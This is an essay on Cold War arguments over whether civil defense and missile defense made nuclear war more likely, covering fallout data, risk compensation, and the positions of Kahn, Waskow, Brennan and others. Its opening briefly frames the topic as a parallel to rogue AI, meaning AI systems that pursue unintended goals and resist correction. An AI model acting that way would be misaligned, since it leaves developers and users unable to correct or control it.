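# Cold War debates over whether civil defense and missile defense made nuclear war more likely, and what they suggest about hardening society against rogue AI

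## What protection meant in the nuclear age and how it might encourage war

During the Cold War, Americans considered two broad ways of protecting themselves from nuclear attack. Civil defense meant protecting people from an attack that got through, with shelters, evacuation, warning systems and stockpiles of supplies. Missile defense, often called ABM after the anti-ballistic missile, meant destroying incoming missiles or warheads before they landed. Officials, strategists and citizens argued over both from the 1950s to the 1980s. Supporters expected protection to save lives and perhaps to discourage an attack. Opponents feared that a country that felt protected would be more willing to fight, or would seem so to its enemies.

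A similar objection now arises over rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and resists correction. If societies harden their institutions and infrastructure against such systems, developers and states might take greater risks with AI.

### Blast, heat and fallout

A nuclear explosion harms people in three main ways. Blast, a wave of high pressure followed by violent winds, knocks down buildings and throws people through the air. Heat, which carries roughly a third of the bomb's energy, burns skin and starts fires. The third is fallout, which is radioactive dust. An explosion at or near ground level scoops up earth and makes it radioactive, and the dust falls downwind over the following hours and days.

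The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, worked through an example for the Senate. In OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a one-megaton bomb, equal in energy to a million tons of TNT, explodes on the ground in Detroit on a clear night, without warning. OTA's estimates, before adding burns and fallout, were these:

| Distance from the explosion | People there at night | Killed | Injured |
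|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.7 miles | 70,000 | 70,000 | 0 |
| 1.7 to 2.7 miles | 250,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.7 to 4.7 miles | 400,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 4.7 to 7.4 miles | 600,000 | Very few | 150,000 |

Most of the dead in the second band die under collapsing buildings. A fallout shelter, a space shielded against radioactive dust, does little for them because it has little resistance to blast. It becomes useful farther out, where houses are still standing when the dust arrives. OTA calculated that, with a northwest wind, the Detroit bomb would drop enough fallout on Cleveland to cause acute radiation sickness in people who neither left nor took effective shelter.

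Time and earth both help protect those people. The intensity of fallout drops to a tenth after 7 hours, a hundredth after 49 hours and a thousandth after two weeks. A dose of 450 rem (a rem is a unit of biological damage from radiation) kills about half of those who receive it within a short time. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an online copy of OTA's civil defense chapter, includes an example of a family that spends a week in an ordinary basement. If 4,000 roentgens (for this purpose, 4,000 rem) accumulate outdoors, the family receives almost 400 rem. Eighteen inches of earth piled against the windows and exposed walls reduces the dose to 40 rem, too little to cause any illness they would notice at the time. Thirty-six inches reduces it to 4. The family also needs food, water and the patience to stay inside, in bad cases for more than a month.

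A blast shelter is much stronger and costlier than a fallout shelter. Pressures of 5 to 10 pounds per square inch (psi) destroy most urban targets. A blast shelter withstands about 10 psi, and 40 to 50 psi is reasonably attainable, according to Atomic Archive. To destroy strong shelters, an attacker would have had to explode weapons lower, which would have wrecked buildings over a smaller area. No shelter would have survived a direct hit. Designing shelters into new buildings was cheaper than adding them to old ones, but protecting the cities that way could have taken 20 years.

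The United States never built blast shelters for its whole population. It mostly looked for fallout shelters in existing city buildings, which were meant to protect people from the dust of explosions elsewhere, such as a Soviet attack on missile silos. The plan therefore suited a war in which the Soviet Union did not attack the city itself. President Kennedy acknowledged this limit in a July 1961 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014), promising only that shelter and warning could save families whom the blast and fire had missed.

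### Deterrence and mutual vulnerability

Whether the Soviet Union would spare cities depended on strategy. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has fired. It usually targets the other side's nuclear forces, which strategists call counterforce. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. American deterrence meant keeping enough survivable forces that the Soviet Union would never be tempted to attack. Once each country could destroy the other's society even after being hit first, the two were in a state of mutual vulnerability.

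OTA reviewed official American studies of a very large nuclear exchange, which generally had the Soviet Union striking first with most of its arsenal and the United States answering with what it had left. In these studies, 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Soviet citizens died within 30 days, so even an effective first strike left the attacker with at least a fifth of its people dead. A counterforce attack on the United States killed from less than 1 percent to 11 percent of Americans, depending largely on the weather and on how many people took shelter. Fallout shelters could reduce deaths by the largest proportion in that smaller war, which is one reason disputes over them were so often about what kind of war leaders had in mind.

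American policy shifted repeatedly over half a century. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and in December 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard 1986), a history by a federal emergency planner, reports that the new agency asked Congress for $403 million, mostly for shelters, and received $31.75 million. President Eisenhower's officials concluded from the hydrogen bomb that cities were doomed and that people should leave them. Then a test in March 1954 showed that lethal fallout could cover thousands of square miles, which revived interest in shelters. By 1958 the government was urging householders to build their own. Kennedy's 1961 speech, made during a crisis over Berlin, set off a boom in home shelters that had faded by the middle of the decade. In 1972 the two powers signed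 the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses. Later in the 1970s American planners returned to evacuation, now called crisis relocation. In 1983 President Reagan announced research on a shield against missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

American civil defense remained small throughout the Cold War. In *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, Yoshpe (1981) concluded that three decades of effort had produced only a marginal program, partly because its strategic effect was uncertain. No American president ever faced a crisis with shelters that would have saved most of the population from a full attack, so evidence of how such protection would have affected a president's judgment has to come from plans, partial programs and other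 countries.

### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint that protection "makes war thinkable", often aimed at strategists such as Herman Kahn, combines four claims. Each can be true or false regardless of the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One argument is that a president who believes the country is better protected may accept a confrontation that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous. This effect is called emboldening. Critics had something like this in mind when, as Blanchard records, they attacked Reagan's civil defense budget as a "warfighting strategy". The way to test the argument is to examine what leaders said and decided in private, especially whether shelters or interceptors entered into their choices at all, because the existence of a civil defense budget doesn't show whether leaders were emboldened.

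A protected public might also tolerate more risk, leaving its leaders freer to take risks. Surveys can help test this, but comparing shelter owners with their neighbors is not enough, because people who already expected war or favored a hard line may have been more likely to buy shelters. Better evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after they gained protection, or from telling only some respondents about a shelter program and comparing their answers with those of the rest.

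Protection could also make war more likely by alarming the adversary, even if it changed no one's conduct at home. Suppose an American president builds shelters purely as a precaution. Soviet planners, who cannot see the motive, may conclude that the United States is preparing to attack and expects to survive the retaliation. Americans reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union. Blanchard describes fears in the early 1980s that large Soviet civil defense efforts, alongside a growing arsenal, pointed to a plan to fight and perhaps win a nuclear war. Evacuation was especially awkward because an order to empty the cities would be a move in the crisis as well as a precaution, which is partly why OTA left it out of its calculations. Evidence of whether protection had this effect has to come from the adversary's own deliberations, intelligence reports and weapons programs.

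The fourth claim is that a limited missile defense could give both sides a reason to strike first. Such a defense might be hopeless against a full attack yet able to stop much of what strategists called ragged retaliation, the weakened and poorly coordinated second strike of a country whose forces have already been hit. Its owner would then expect to suffer less by striking first than by waiting. The other side can make the same calculation and may decide to fire before it loses the chance. First-strike stability is the degree to which neither side, in a crisis, would expect to do better by striking first than by waiting. The claim does not depend on anyone feeling safer, and force models can test it if their assumptions about accuracy, warning and interception are sound.

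### What car safety rules reveal about risk compensation

The claims about leaders and the public both rest on risk compensation, the idea that people may offset part of a safety gain by behaving less carefully. Researchers have studied it most thoroughly on the roads, where there are many accidents to count.

The best-known study, published by the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman in 1975, examined the first federal rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in American cars. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices. Peltzman found that drivers' responses had offset the benefit almost completely. The devices saved some occupants, but more pedestrians were killed and nonfatal accidents increased. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece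 of work" and said that critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the effect.

Researchers have disputed for fifty years whether drivers offset the benefit of safety devices by driving less carefully. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the devices' engineering benefit was much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, judged the offset important, though their estimate was imprecise.

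A later study, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering's *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), tracked 1,307 individual motorists in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them moved to a car with an airbag, and a similar number to one with antilock brakes. Engineers had expected the first airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20 percent and of death by up to 40 percent. The researchers found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, which would be complete compensation. But they had no direct measure of how people drove, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so few that the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

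Evidence from seat belt laws, however, suggests that protection does not always make people more reckless. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared American states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among vehicle occupants. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but the main estimates showed no such rise. Some estimates that gave populous states more weight did show one, so the laws may have made some drivers more reckless.

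Researchers disagree even about how much seat belts improve safety. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) report that studies based on crash tests and accident reports estimate that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while statewide data suggest about 10 percent. They attribute the gap to changes in how people drive and to careful people being more likely to buckle up in the first place. Part of the gap probably also exists because a seat belt law changes the habits of only some drivers.

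So risk compensation on the roads can be complete, partial or close to nil, and its size has to be measured case by case. Evidence about drivers is also weak evidence about presidents. A driver benefits from speed on every trip and usually comes to no harm. What a president gains from a nuclear confrontation is much less clear, and even a well-sheltered country could lose millions of people.

### When protection does net harm

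Suppose that protection does make war more likely. It may still save lives on balance, because war, if it comes, kills fewer people. The sum is simple. Let *p* be the chance of war without protection and *H* the harm such a war would do. With protection the chance becomes *p′* and the harm *H′*. Protection does net harm only if

*p′* × *H′* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p′*/*p* > *H*/*H′*.

Protection does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of war by a larger factor than it reduces the harm if war comes. If a war has a 1 in 100 chance of happening over some period and would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 1 million. If shelters halve the deaths, the chance of war must more than double, to above 2 in 100, before the shelters raise the expected toll. At 1.5 in 100 the expected toll is 750,000, so the shelters would still be worth having even though the critics would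 be right that they had made war more likely.

The fewer lives protection saves, the smaller the rise in the chance of war needed to outweigh its benefit. In one of OTA's cases, the Soviet Union attacks American oil refineries with ten missiles. If the warheads exploded at ground level, using the best fallout shelters near people's homes would cut American deaths by a third. Protection that good would do net harm if it raised the chance of war by more than half. If it saved only a tenth of the victims, a rise of just over 11 percent would be enough.

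Two complications tend to favor the critics. First, American shelters protect only Americans. If a war would kill 100 million Americans and 100 million people elsewhere, halving the American deaths would cut the total by only a quarter, and a one-third increase in the chance of war would cancel the gain. Like Peltzman's pedestrians, people elsewhere bear the added risk without the added protection. Second, leaders act on the protection they believe they have. A president who thinks shelters will save half the population, when they will really save a tenth, may take risks suited to the higher figure.

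Third, the formula does not require *p′* to be larger than *p*. If protection discouraged an attack, as its advocates argued, both the chance of war and the harm would fall, and there would be no trade-off.

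## The case for protection: deterrence, insurance and resistance to blackmail

Many advocates of protection denied that it involved a trade-off. They expected shelters and interceptors both to save lives if war came and to discourage the Soviet threats that might lead to war. Herman Kahn, who later co-founded the Hudson Institute, made the fullest case. He was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter (2010).

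Kahn had already directed a study of shelters, evacuation and economic recovery. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) argued that such measures deserved serious attention because they might give the United States a reasonable chance of surviving a nuclear war as a nation, and might also increase its "freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy. RAND listed this second effect as a benefit, though it is very close to what critics of shelters feared.

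### Three kinds of deterrence

Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished three kinds of deterrence that people usually treated as one. Type I deterrence prevents a direct attack on the country. Type II deterrence uses the threat of nuclear war to prevent extreme provocations short of a direct attack, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Type III deterrence prevents lesser provocations by leading the other side to expect a limited response, military or not, that would make the provocations unprofitable.

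Deterring a direct attack on the United States requires weapons that can survive one and strike back, and shelters add little to that. Protecting Western Europe with nuclear threats is harder, because the United States would have to respond to a Soviet invasion by using nuclear weapons first, and then absorb the Soviet retaliation. Kahn thought that people who trusted in mutual vulnerability had solved the problem of direct attack and wrongly assumed they had also solved the problem of Europe.

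The Soviet Union also had weapons meant to deter a direct attack by the United States. An American threat to fire first over Europe could work only if Soviet leaders doubted that those weapons would prevent such an attack. The policy was meant to create that doubt, but the doubt was also dangerous, because leaders who expect an attack may strike first.

In passages that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn warned against making an enemy more insecure than necessary, and observed that almost all experts on the Soviet Union thought it might strike if it believed an American strike was coming. He proposed building forces that could survive an attack, so that neither side would need to rush to launch one. But he also wrote in the same book that striking first would bring an advantage in most situations short of automatic mutual annihilation, and shelters do not remove that advantage.

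### Why the number of dead mattered

Most people in the 1950s spoke of nuclear war as the end of everything. If they were right, shelters were pointless and so were threats. Kahn replied that a war could be an unprecedented catastrophe and still leave a country that would recover, and that how long recovery took would depend heavily on how many people died. *On Thermonuclear War* sets out the relationship in a table of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes:

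| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

*Its only 20 million killed …* (Lewis, 2004) quotes Kahn's estimate that military and civilian measures together might reduce American casualties from 50–100 million to 2–20 million. Kahn argued that Soviet leaders might feel they had an almost free hand at the higher figure but would have to be careful at the lower one.

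Kahn's recovery times are the weakest part of this case. He supported them partly by pointing to the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth and rebuilt within six years. But the Germans occupied an area with about 40 percent of Soviet industry, and the rest of the country could go on producing. A large nuclear attack might leave no such region. Two decades later, OTA concluded that the effects of nuclear war that cannot be calculated are at least as important as those that can.

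It is also hard to believe that a president would treat 20 million deaths, roughly fifty times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War, as a tolerable risk. Lewis, a nuclear policy scholar, noticed that *Victory Is Possible*, a 1980 article by the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne, later used the same figure. It argued that reducing American casualties to about 20 million would make American threats more credible. Kahn's argument requires only that Soviet leaders cannot rule out a president accepting such losses. But if their doubt is enough, it is less obvious that the United States needed shelters to create it.

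### The blackmail argument

Kahn's main example of nuclear blackmail was Berlin. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union wanted American, British and French troops out of it. In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn imagined a new crisis there two or three years later, in which the United States could retaliate against a direct attack but was otherwise poorly prepared.

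The argument starts from the premise that a country unable to survive a nuclear war cannot credibly threaten to start one for an ally. If the Soviet reply would kill most Americans, firing missiles to save West Berlin would be far worse for the United States than losing the city. Kahn compared this vulnerability to signing a nonaggression treaty with the Soviet Union and handing over almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it.

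The economist Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, gives a good reason to doubt this premise. Even retaliation after a direct attack may be irrational, because by then it saves nobody and may provoke another attack. The threat of it still deters, because no attacker can be sure that people under that much stress will act rationally. Rothenberg extended the point to conventional war, where neither side can know how far it can safely go before events get out of control. The nuclear balance therefore probably deterred major provocations of every kind, though it might do nothing to stop minor ones and could even encourage them. On this view, West Berlin had some protection even if no sane president would have started a nuclear war over it.

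The opponent also has to know that the threat is empty. In Kahn's scenario, American diplomats hint that their country will do something very violent, but they avoid details because nothing they could describe would be believable. Soviet officials promise to kill any soldiers and burn any tanks sent to the city, and they mention the rockets aimed at American cities. But the Soviet leaders would have to be very sure that the threat was empty, because they would be staking their own country on a judgment about what an American president would do under extreme pressure, and they could not test that judgment in advance.

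Kahn concluded that the United States would have to back down, probably by finding a face-saving way to abandon the city. The Soviet Union would be in just as much danger from a war, but it could apply pressure gradually and leave the Americans to decide whether to start one, so the two sides could be equally vulnerable without having equal bargaining power.

However, a country in that position has choices besides nuclear war and surrender, such as rearming. Kahn thought that if the Soviet Union humiliated the United States over Berlin, Americans would probably double their military budget to around $100 billion a year and buy large conventional forces as well as civil defense. The Soviet Union would gain a city but face a much stronger enemy. Kahn had in mind the Korean War, when Congress went from arguing over a defense budget of about $16 billion to authorizing $60 billion within a year.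 The threat to rearm was believable, and the United States could make it without having built any shelters. Kahn also accepted that small provocations called for conventional forces, because allies would find a threat of general war either unbelievable or too dangerous.

The Western powers stayed in West Berlin even though they had very little civil defense. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the United States had many more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the 1961 crisis, so its position was not quite as weak as the one Kahn had described. The 1970s are a fairer test, because the two arsenals were much closer to equal by then. American civil defense was still marginal, and the United States did not surrender an ally to a nuclear ultimatum in that decade either.

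### Evacuation as a bargaining move

Kahn considered a nuclear attack without warning very unlikely. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), he recalled polls from around 1960 that asked analysts how a nuclear war would probably begin. Nearly all of them expected a tense crisis first, and ranked a surprise attack on cities as the least likely start. They also admitted to spending about 90 percent of their effort on that case, because it was the easiest to study.

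If days or weeks of tension preceded a war, a government could use the time to evacuate its cities. This would save lives and strengthen its bargaining position. Each side in such a crisis tells the other that nothing at stake is worth a nuclear war, so somebody must be reasonable, "and it isn't going to be me." A government that has moved its people to safety can say this more convincingly. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranges the possible moves in a crisis on a ladder of 44 rungs. It puts the evacuation of about 20 percent of city dwellers on rung 17, just above nuclear ultimatums, and the evacuation of 95 percent on rung 30, well above the first use of nuclear weapons.

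Kahn told the committee that protection did not have to work to be useful in this way. Americans would probably back down if they thought Soviet leaders had confidence in their own defenses, whether or not that confidence was justified. This is a shrewd point about bargaining, but it is a poor argument for protection, because leaders who mistakenly believe they are safe are the most likely to go too far.

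An evacuation could also look like preparation for an American attack, the thing Kahn thought most likely to provoke a Soviet one. Kahn and colleagues at the Hudson Institute developed a more hopeful version called mobilization warfare. In this scenario, two frightened superpowers would race for six months to two years to build up their weapons and defenses, and the one that did it better would win the diplomatic contest without fighting. They drew on the months of "phony war" after Germany invaded Poland in 1939, when the two sides prepared but hardly fought. The summer of 1914 is a less comforting precedent, since each power's mobilization hurried the others toward war. Kahn admitted to the committee that Hudson's analysts had looked back at how the First World War began and had not found it a plausible scenario.

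### Insurance and bargaining

Advocates often argued both that protection was like insurance, saving lives if war came without affecting whether it came, and that it helped leaders stand firm against threats. President Kennedy made the insurance argument in May 1961, telling Congress that civil defense was not needed to deter an attack if the country had enough retaliatory weapons, and was no substitute for them if it did not. He justified civil defense on the grounds that deterrence could fail through accident, miscalculation or irrationality. Kahn combined the two arguments in one sentence, recommending that the country prepare to survive a war both as insurance and so that it could resist threats of war or make its own.

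If protection doesn't change the chance of war, any lives it saves are a gain, and the only questions are how many it would save and at what cost. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that few people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had used the crude shelters there, but that most of those who did had survived, even directly under the explosions. Nitze had helped run the official American survey of the bombing, which concluded that known techniques could reduce casualties to a twentieth or less.

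Nitze added that modern weapons were not so different, since the most numerous American warheads had less than twice the equivalent explosive power of those bombs. But Americans would have been sheltering from Soviet warheads, and Rothenberg had described the Soviet force as specialized in very large weapons. So the survey's figure is a poor guide to what American shelters could have done in the 1970s.

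The bargaining claim is different because it accepts that protection changes what leaders do. With protection, a president who would otherwise have given way stands firm. Kahn and the critics agreed on this but disagreed about what would follow. The chance of war falls if the Soviet Union expects firmness and does not start a crisis, but rises if it starts one anyway and neither government will retreat.

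The midpoints of Kahn's ranges are 11 million American deaths with protection (2 to 20 million) and 75 million without it (50 to 100 million). If protection had made that much difference, the chance of war could have risen more than sixfold before expected deaths increased. A program that saved only a tenth of the victims would have left much less room for a rise in the chance of war, so the case for it would have depended on the bargaining claim being true.

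The value of shelters as insurance also does not depend on what the other side has. An American shelter saves the same people whether or not Moscow has shelters. But the bargaining advantage disappears if both governments are equally well protected, because each can then refuse to back down, and both may be more willing to hold out. Anyone who recommended shelters as a way to bargain more firmly was therefore recommending that the United States stay better protected than the Soviet Union.

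Some advocates were willing to accept more risk to save lives. Kahn told the Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976 that the most important job of civil defense was to protect people whom the enemy was not trying to kill. He was prepared to believe that this would weaken deterrence, but still wanted to do it: "Deterrence is not the sole objective of policy." Kahn explained that an attacker planning a limited strike on the Soviet Union would want to leave Moscow and Leningrad standing as bargaining assets, and would find the planning easier if those cities were safe from stray damage. This is a more candid defense of insurance than Kennedy's, because it concedes that civil defense might make war more likely.

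The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, claimed more for shelters than Kennedy did. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), Teller argued that shelters would help to deter an attack, since an aggressor has less to gain from hitting a country that will survive and recover. But Kennedy had already told Congress that the threat of retaliation deters an attack whether or not the victim has shelters. Shelters could add to that deterrence only if the attacker aimed to destroy the population, or if some American forces or factories survived because of them.

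Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics who led a major study of civil defense in 1963, was more worried about Soviet evacuation. If the Soviet government evacuated its cities and then issued an ultimatum, an American president with no similar plan would have to respond while Americans were still at home. Wigner wanted shelters to deter Soviet leaders from trying this. Rothenberg's doubts about the blackmail argument apply to this version too, because Soviet leaders could not have known that the president would give in.

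### Brennan's case for defending both sides

Donald Brennan, a mathematician and Kahn's colleague at Hudson, made an argument for missile defense that did not depend on staying ahead of the Soviet Union. Brennan (1969), in *The case for missile defense*, objected to a policy that measured American security by the number of Soviet citizens the United States could kill. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes his best-known line: "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians." Soviet leaders presumably preferred live Russians to dead Americans, and both sides could get what they wanted if each spent its money on defending its own people.

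The United States was then debating Safeguard, a system that President Nixon had proposed mainly to protect missile silos. Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, supported it but considered it far too small. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to build much larger systems designed to save lives, and he also favored negotiations between them. In a 1962 passage that Wohlstetter includes, Kahn had suggested how defenses might help such negotiations. When neither side has any defense, a few hidden missiles could be decisive, so neither dares to disarm. A little cheating would matter much less if both sides had good defenses. Kahn expected both governments to remain cautious, since neither could be certain that its defense would work.

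Brennan's plan would have been hard to carry out because each side could respond to the other's interceptors by adding warheads. It might prefer to, since it would not trust the other to stop at defense. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) records this objection in a foreword to the Gaither panel's 1957 shelter proposals, noting that an adversary would look for weapons to overwhelm the interceptors or consider attacking first. Kahn also doubted the technology, writing in 1960 that missile defense would probably not work well against a massive Soviet attack. Brennan's plan therefore needed strict limits on offensive missiles before the defenses could do much good, and those were the limits the two governments found hardest to agree on.

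### The dispute over Soviet civil defense

In the 1970s advocates of protection reversed the blackmail argument, claiming that the Soviet Union could survive a war and the United States could not. Leon Gouré, a political scientist who had studied Soviet civil defense at RAND and then at the University of Miami, relied heavily on Soviet manuals and articles to describe an extensive program of shelters, evacuation plans and public training. T. K. Jones, a Boeing analyst who later became notorious for remarks about digging shelters, calculated that evacuation and simple shelters could limit Soviet deaths to a few percent of the population. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress in 1976 that well over half of Soviet citizens received compulsory training and that a deputy minister of defense ran the program.

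Nitze explained why this might matter in an article he read to the Joint Committee on Defense Production. In his scenario, the Soviet Union attacks American nuclear forces and spares the cities. The president could still retaliate, but Soviet citizens have taken cover and Americans have not, so retaliating would expose Americans to a far worse blow than Soviet citizens would suffer. Soviet leaders who expected the president to reason this way could demand concessions without firing anything. Nitze considered a larger American civil defense program the quickest and cheapest remedy, but he thought voters at the time would not support it.

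Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, was skeptical. He asked why a large program that the Soviet Union had run since the Second World War had suddenly become alarming, and why, if the gap was so dangerous, the administration had proposed what amounted to a cut of about 25 percent in its own civil defense budget. He also asked whether the Soviet program came from a willingness to fight a nuclear war or from fear that American strength would make one unavoidable. Nobody could tell from the manuals, because a government with either motive would print much the same instructions.

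Two U.S. government studies in 1978 tested the claims about survival. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense*, released in July, estimated that casualties would be well over 100 million if the Soviet government had only a few hours to prepare. A few days of preparation could reduce the number by more than half, mostly through evacuation. If the government had a week or more to finish evacuating the cities and protect the evacuees, casualties might fall to the low tens of millions. In December the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also found that tens of millions of Soviet citizens could die even after an evacuation, and that the United States could raise the toll by targeting the areas where evacuees had gone.

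So the program could have saved an enormous number of lives, as its admirers said, but only after a week of preparations that American satellites would almost certainly have seen. During that week the United States could have sent more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert. Nitze's scenario requires Soviet leaders to give up surprise to save their people and still catch American forces unprepared. In *Politically unthinkable*, a study of these American debates about a Soviet first strike, Michaels (2024) argues that such scenarios should also account for how politically difficult it would be to use nuclear weapons at all.

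The CIA also judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident of how much civil defense would protect them, and that their existing program would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. The agency inferred this from the uncertainties of nuclear war, without access to Soviet leaders' private discussions, so it is only an informed opinion. If the CIA was right, its judgment weakened the case for matching the Soviet program to prevent blackmail, and gave some reason to doubt that the much smaller American program could have made a president bolder.

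## The case against shelters: protection as preparation for war

Arthur Waskow thought, as Kahn did, that shelters could make the United States firmer in a crisis, and he opposed them partly for that reason. Waskow, a freelance writer and former congressional aide, gave the opponents' argument in unusual detail in *Civil defense: Both red and dead* (1961). The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, published the pamphlet. Waskow argued that a shelter program would make nuclear war more likely, save nobody from it, and put much of the economy and private life under government control.

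### Waskow's argument

Waskow began with a dispute inside the Pentagon. Some officers, mostly in the Air Force, favored planning for a counterforce war, in which both sides would spare cities. Such a war is possible only if civilians can be kept safe. Hydrogen bombs do damage over such large areas that distance alone would not protect civilians, so counterforce planners also wanted civil defense.

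Planners disagreed about what kind of shelters to build. Those who expected the Soviet Union to attack American bases first wanted fallout shelters for everyone, and calculated that perhaps 30 million Americans would die in the direct attack. Others thought the United States might fire first, for example after a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They wanted to move city dwellers into huge underground blast shelters before the president issued an ultimatum.

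Waskow's next premise was that counterforce gives an advantage to whoever fires first, so in a crisis either government might attack simply because it expected the other to.

Supporters said that shelters would "stiffen the national will", which Waskow took to mean that Americans would go to the brink of war over places like Berlin instead of negotiating. Even shelters that didn't work, he argued, might push a future administration into a more belligerent position if enough voters and officials believed in them.

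Many Army and Navy officers preferred what Waskow called a stable deterrent, in which each country would have a small, well-protected force, such as missiles on submarines, and deliberately leave its people, industry and government unprotected. After an attack, each would be willing to retaliate because it would have nothing left to lose. Waskow acknowledged that both governments would be offering their populations as hostages. He wanted this arrangement only as a temporary step toward disarmament, because he expected that more countries would acquire hydrogen bombs and that new technology would make the submarines vulnerable.

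### Would shelters help a first strike?

Shelters help an attacker only by reducing the harm from the victim's retaliation, so their value to the attacker depends on how many weapons the victim has left. In 1961 the Soviet Union might have had very few left after an American first strike. The American Prospect (1994) reports that American intelligence found four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place that year, all on low alert at one test site, while the United States had more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs.

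Some officials had considered using that advantage. Foreign Policy In Focus, drawing on Fred Kaplan's history of American nuclear strategy, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff studied how the United States could carry out a first strike. The study horrified Marcus Raskin, a White House aide who was also reviewing a national civil defense proposal. Raskin opposed the proposal because he thought Soviet leaders would see it as a sign that the United States meant to strike first. He also feared that winning public support for it would take a propaganda campaign that made the country more authoritarian.

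So it was reasonable in 1961 to worry about shelters combined with a first strike. The worry weakened as the Soviet Union built more missiles and protected them better, because shelters could no longer have reduced American losses to a level a president was likely to accept.

The strength of the case against shelters also depends on the kind of shelter. A 1963 study of civil defense and arms control, edited by the missile defense advocate Donald Brennan and summarized by the Department of the Army (1967), found that fallout shelters had little strategic importance. It noted that the Soviet civil defense program had not caused the United States to change its forces or plans. Blast shelters and evacuation could matter much more. This fits Waskow's account, in which the planners who wanted underground cities were the ones preparing for the United States to fire first. But Kennedy was proposing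 fallout shelters, so Waskow's argument was strongest against shelters the government was not planning to build.

Waskow showed that counterforce planners needed shelters, but it doesn't follow that everyone who wanted shelters was planning a counterforce war. At a 1965 panel that the Army survey also covers, David Cavers, another critic, said a massive program could have only two justifications: to protect Americans from retaliation after an American first strike, or to reduce their losses in a Soviet attack. Cavers rejected both, but the wish to reduce losses is enough to explain why a cautious government might build shelters.

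The connection between shelters and counterforce returned in the mid-1970s. In January 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced plans for much more accurate missiles. According to the introduction to a 1976 debate between Broyles, Wigner and Drell, the Pentagon then raised the possibility of a limited war against the other side's forces, with civil defense to keep civilian deaths low. This was close to the strategy Waskow had described thirteen years earlier.

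### The Operation Alert protests

Pacifists had already been protesting Operation Alert, an annual civil defense drill, for six years when Waskow's pamphlet appeared. In the drill on June 15, 1955, President Eisenhower and 15,000 officials left Washington for secret shelters, and New Yorkers had to take cover for ten minutes from an imaginary five-megaton bomb dropped on Brooklyn. New York State had made refusing to take cover punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail, according to PBS.

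Twenty-eight people sat down on benches in City Hall Park and stayed there. They included Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, the minister A. J. Muste and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin. Arthur Brown recounts the events in *What Happened on June 15?*, a pamphlet for their defense committee. Police arrested them all, along with a shoeshine man who was getting a drink of water nearby. A magistrate called them "murderers" who had contributed to the theoretical deaths of three million New Yorkers, and set bail at $1,500 each. Police did not arrest any of the roughly 20,000 baseball fans who had also stayed in their seats at Yankee Stadium.

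Another magistrate found the protesters guilty that December but suspended their sentences. Some appealed. The Supreme Court eventually declined to take the case, with only Justice William O. Douglas voting to hear it, according to CONELRAD (2010), a blog about Cold War culture.

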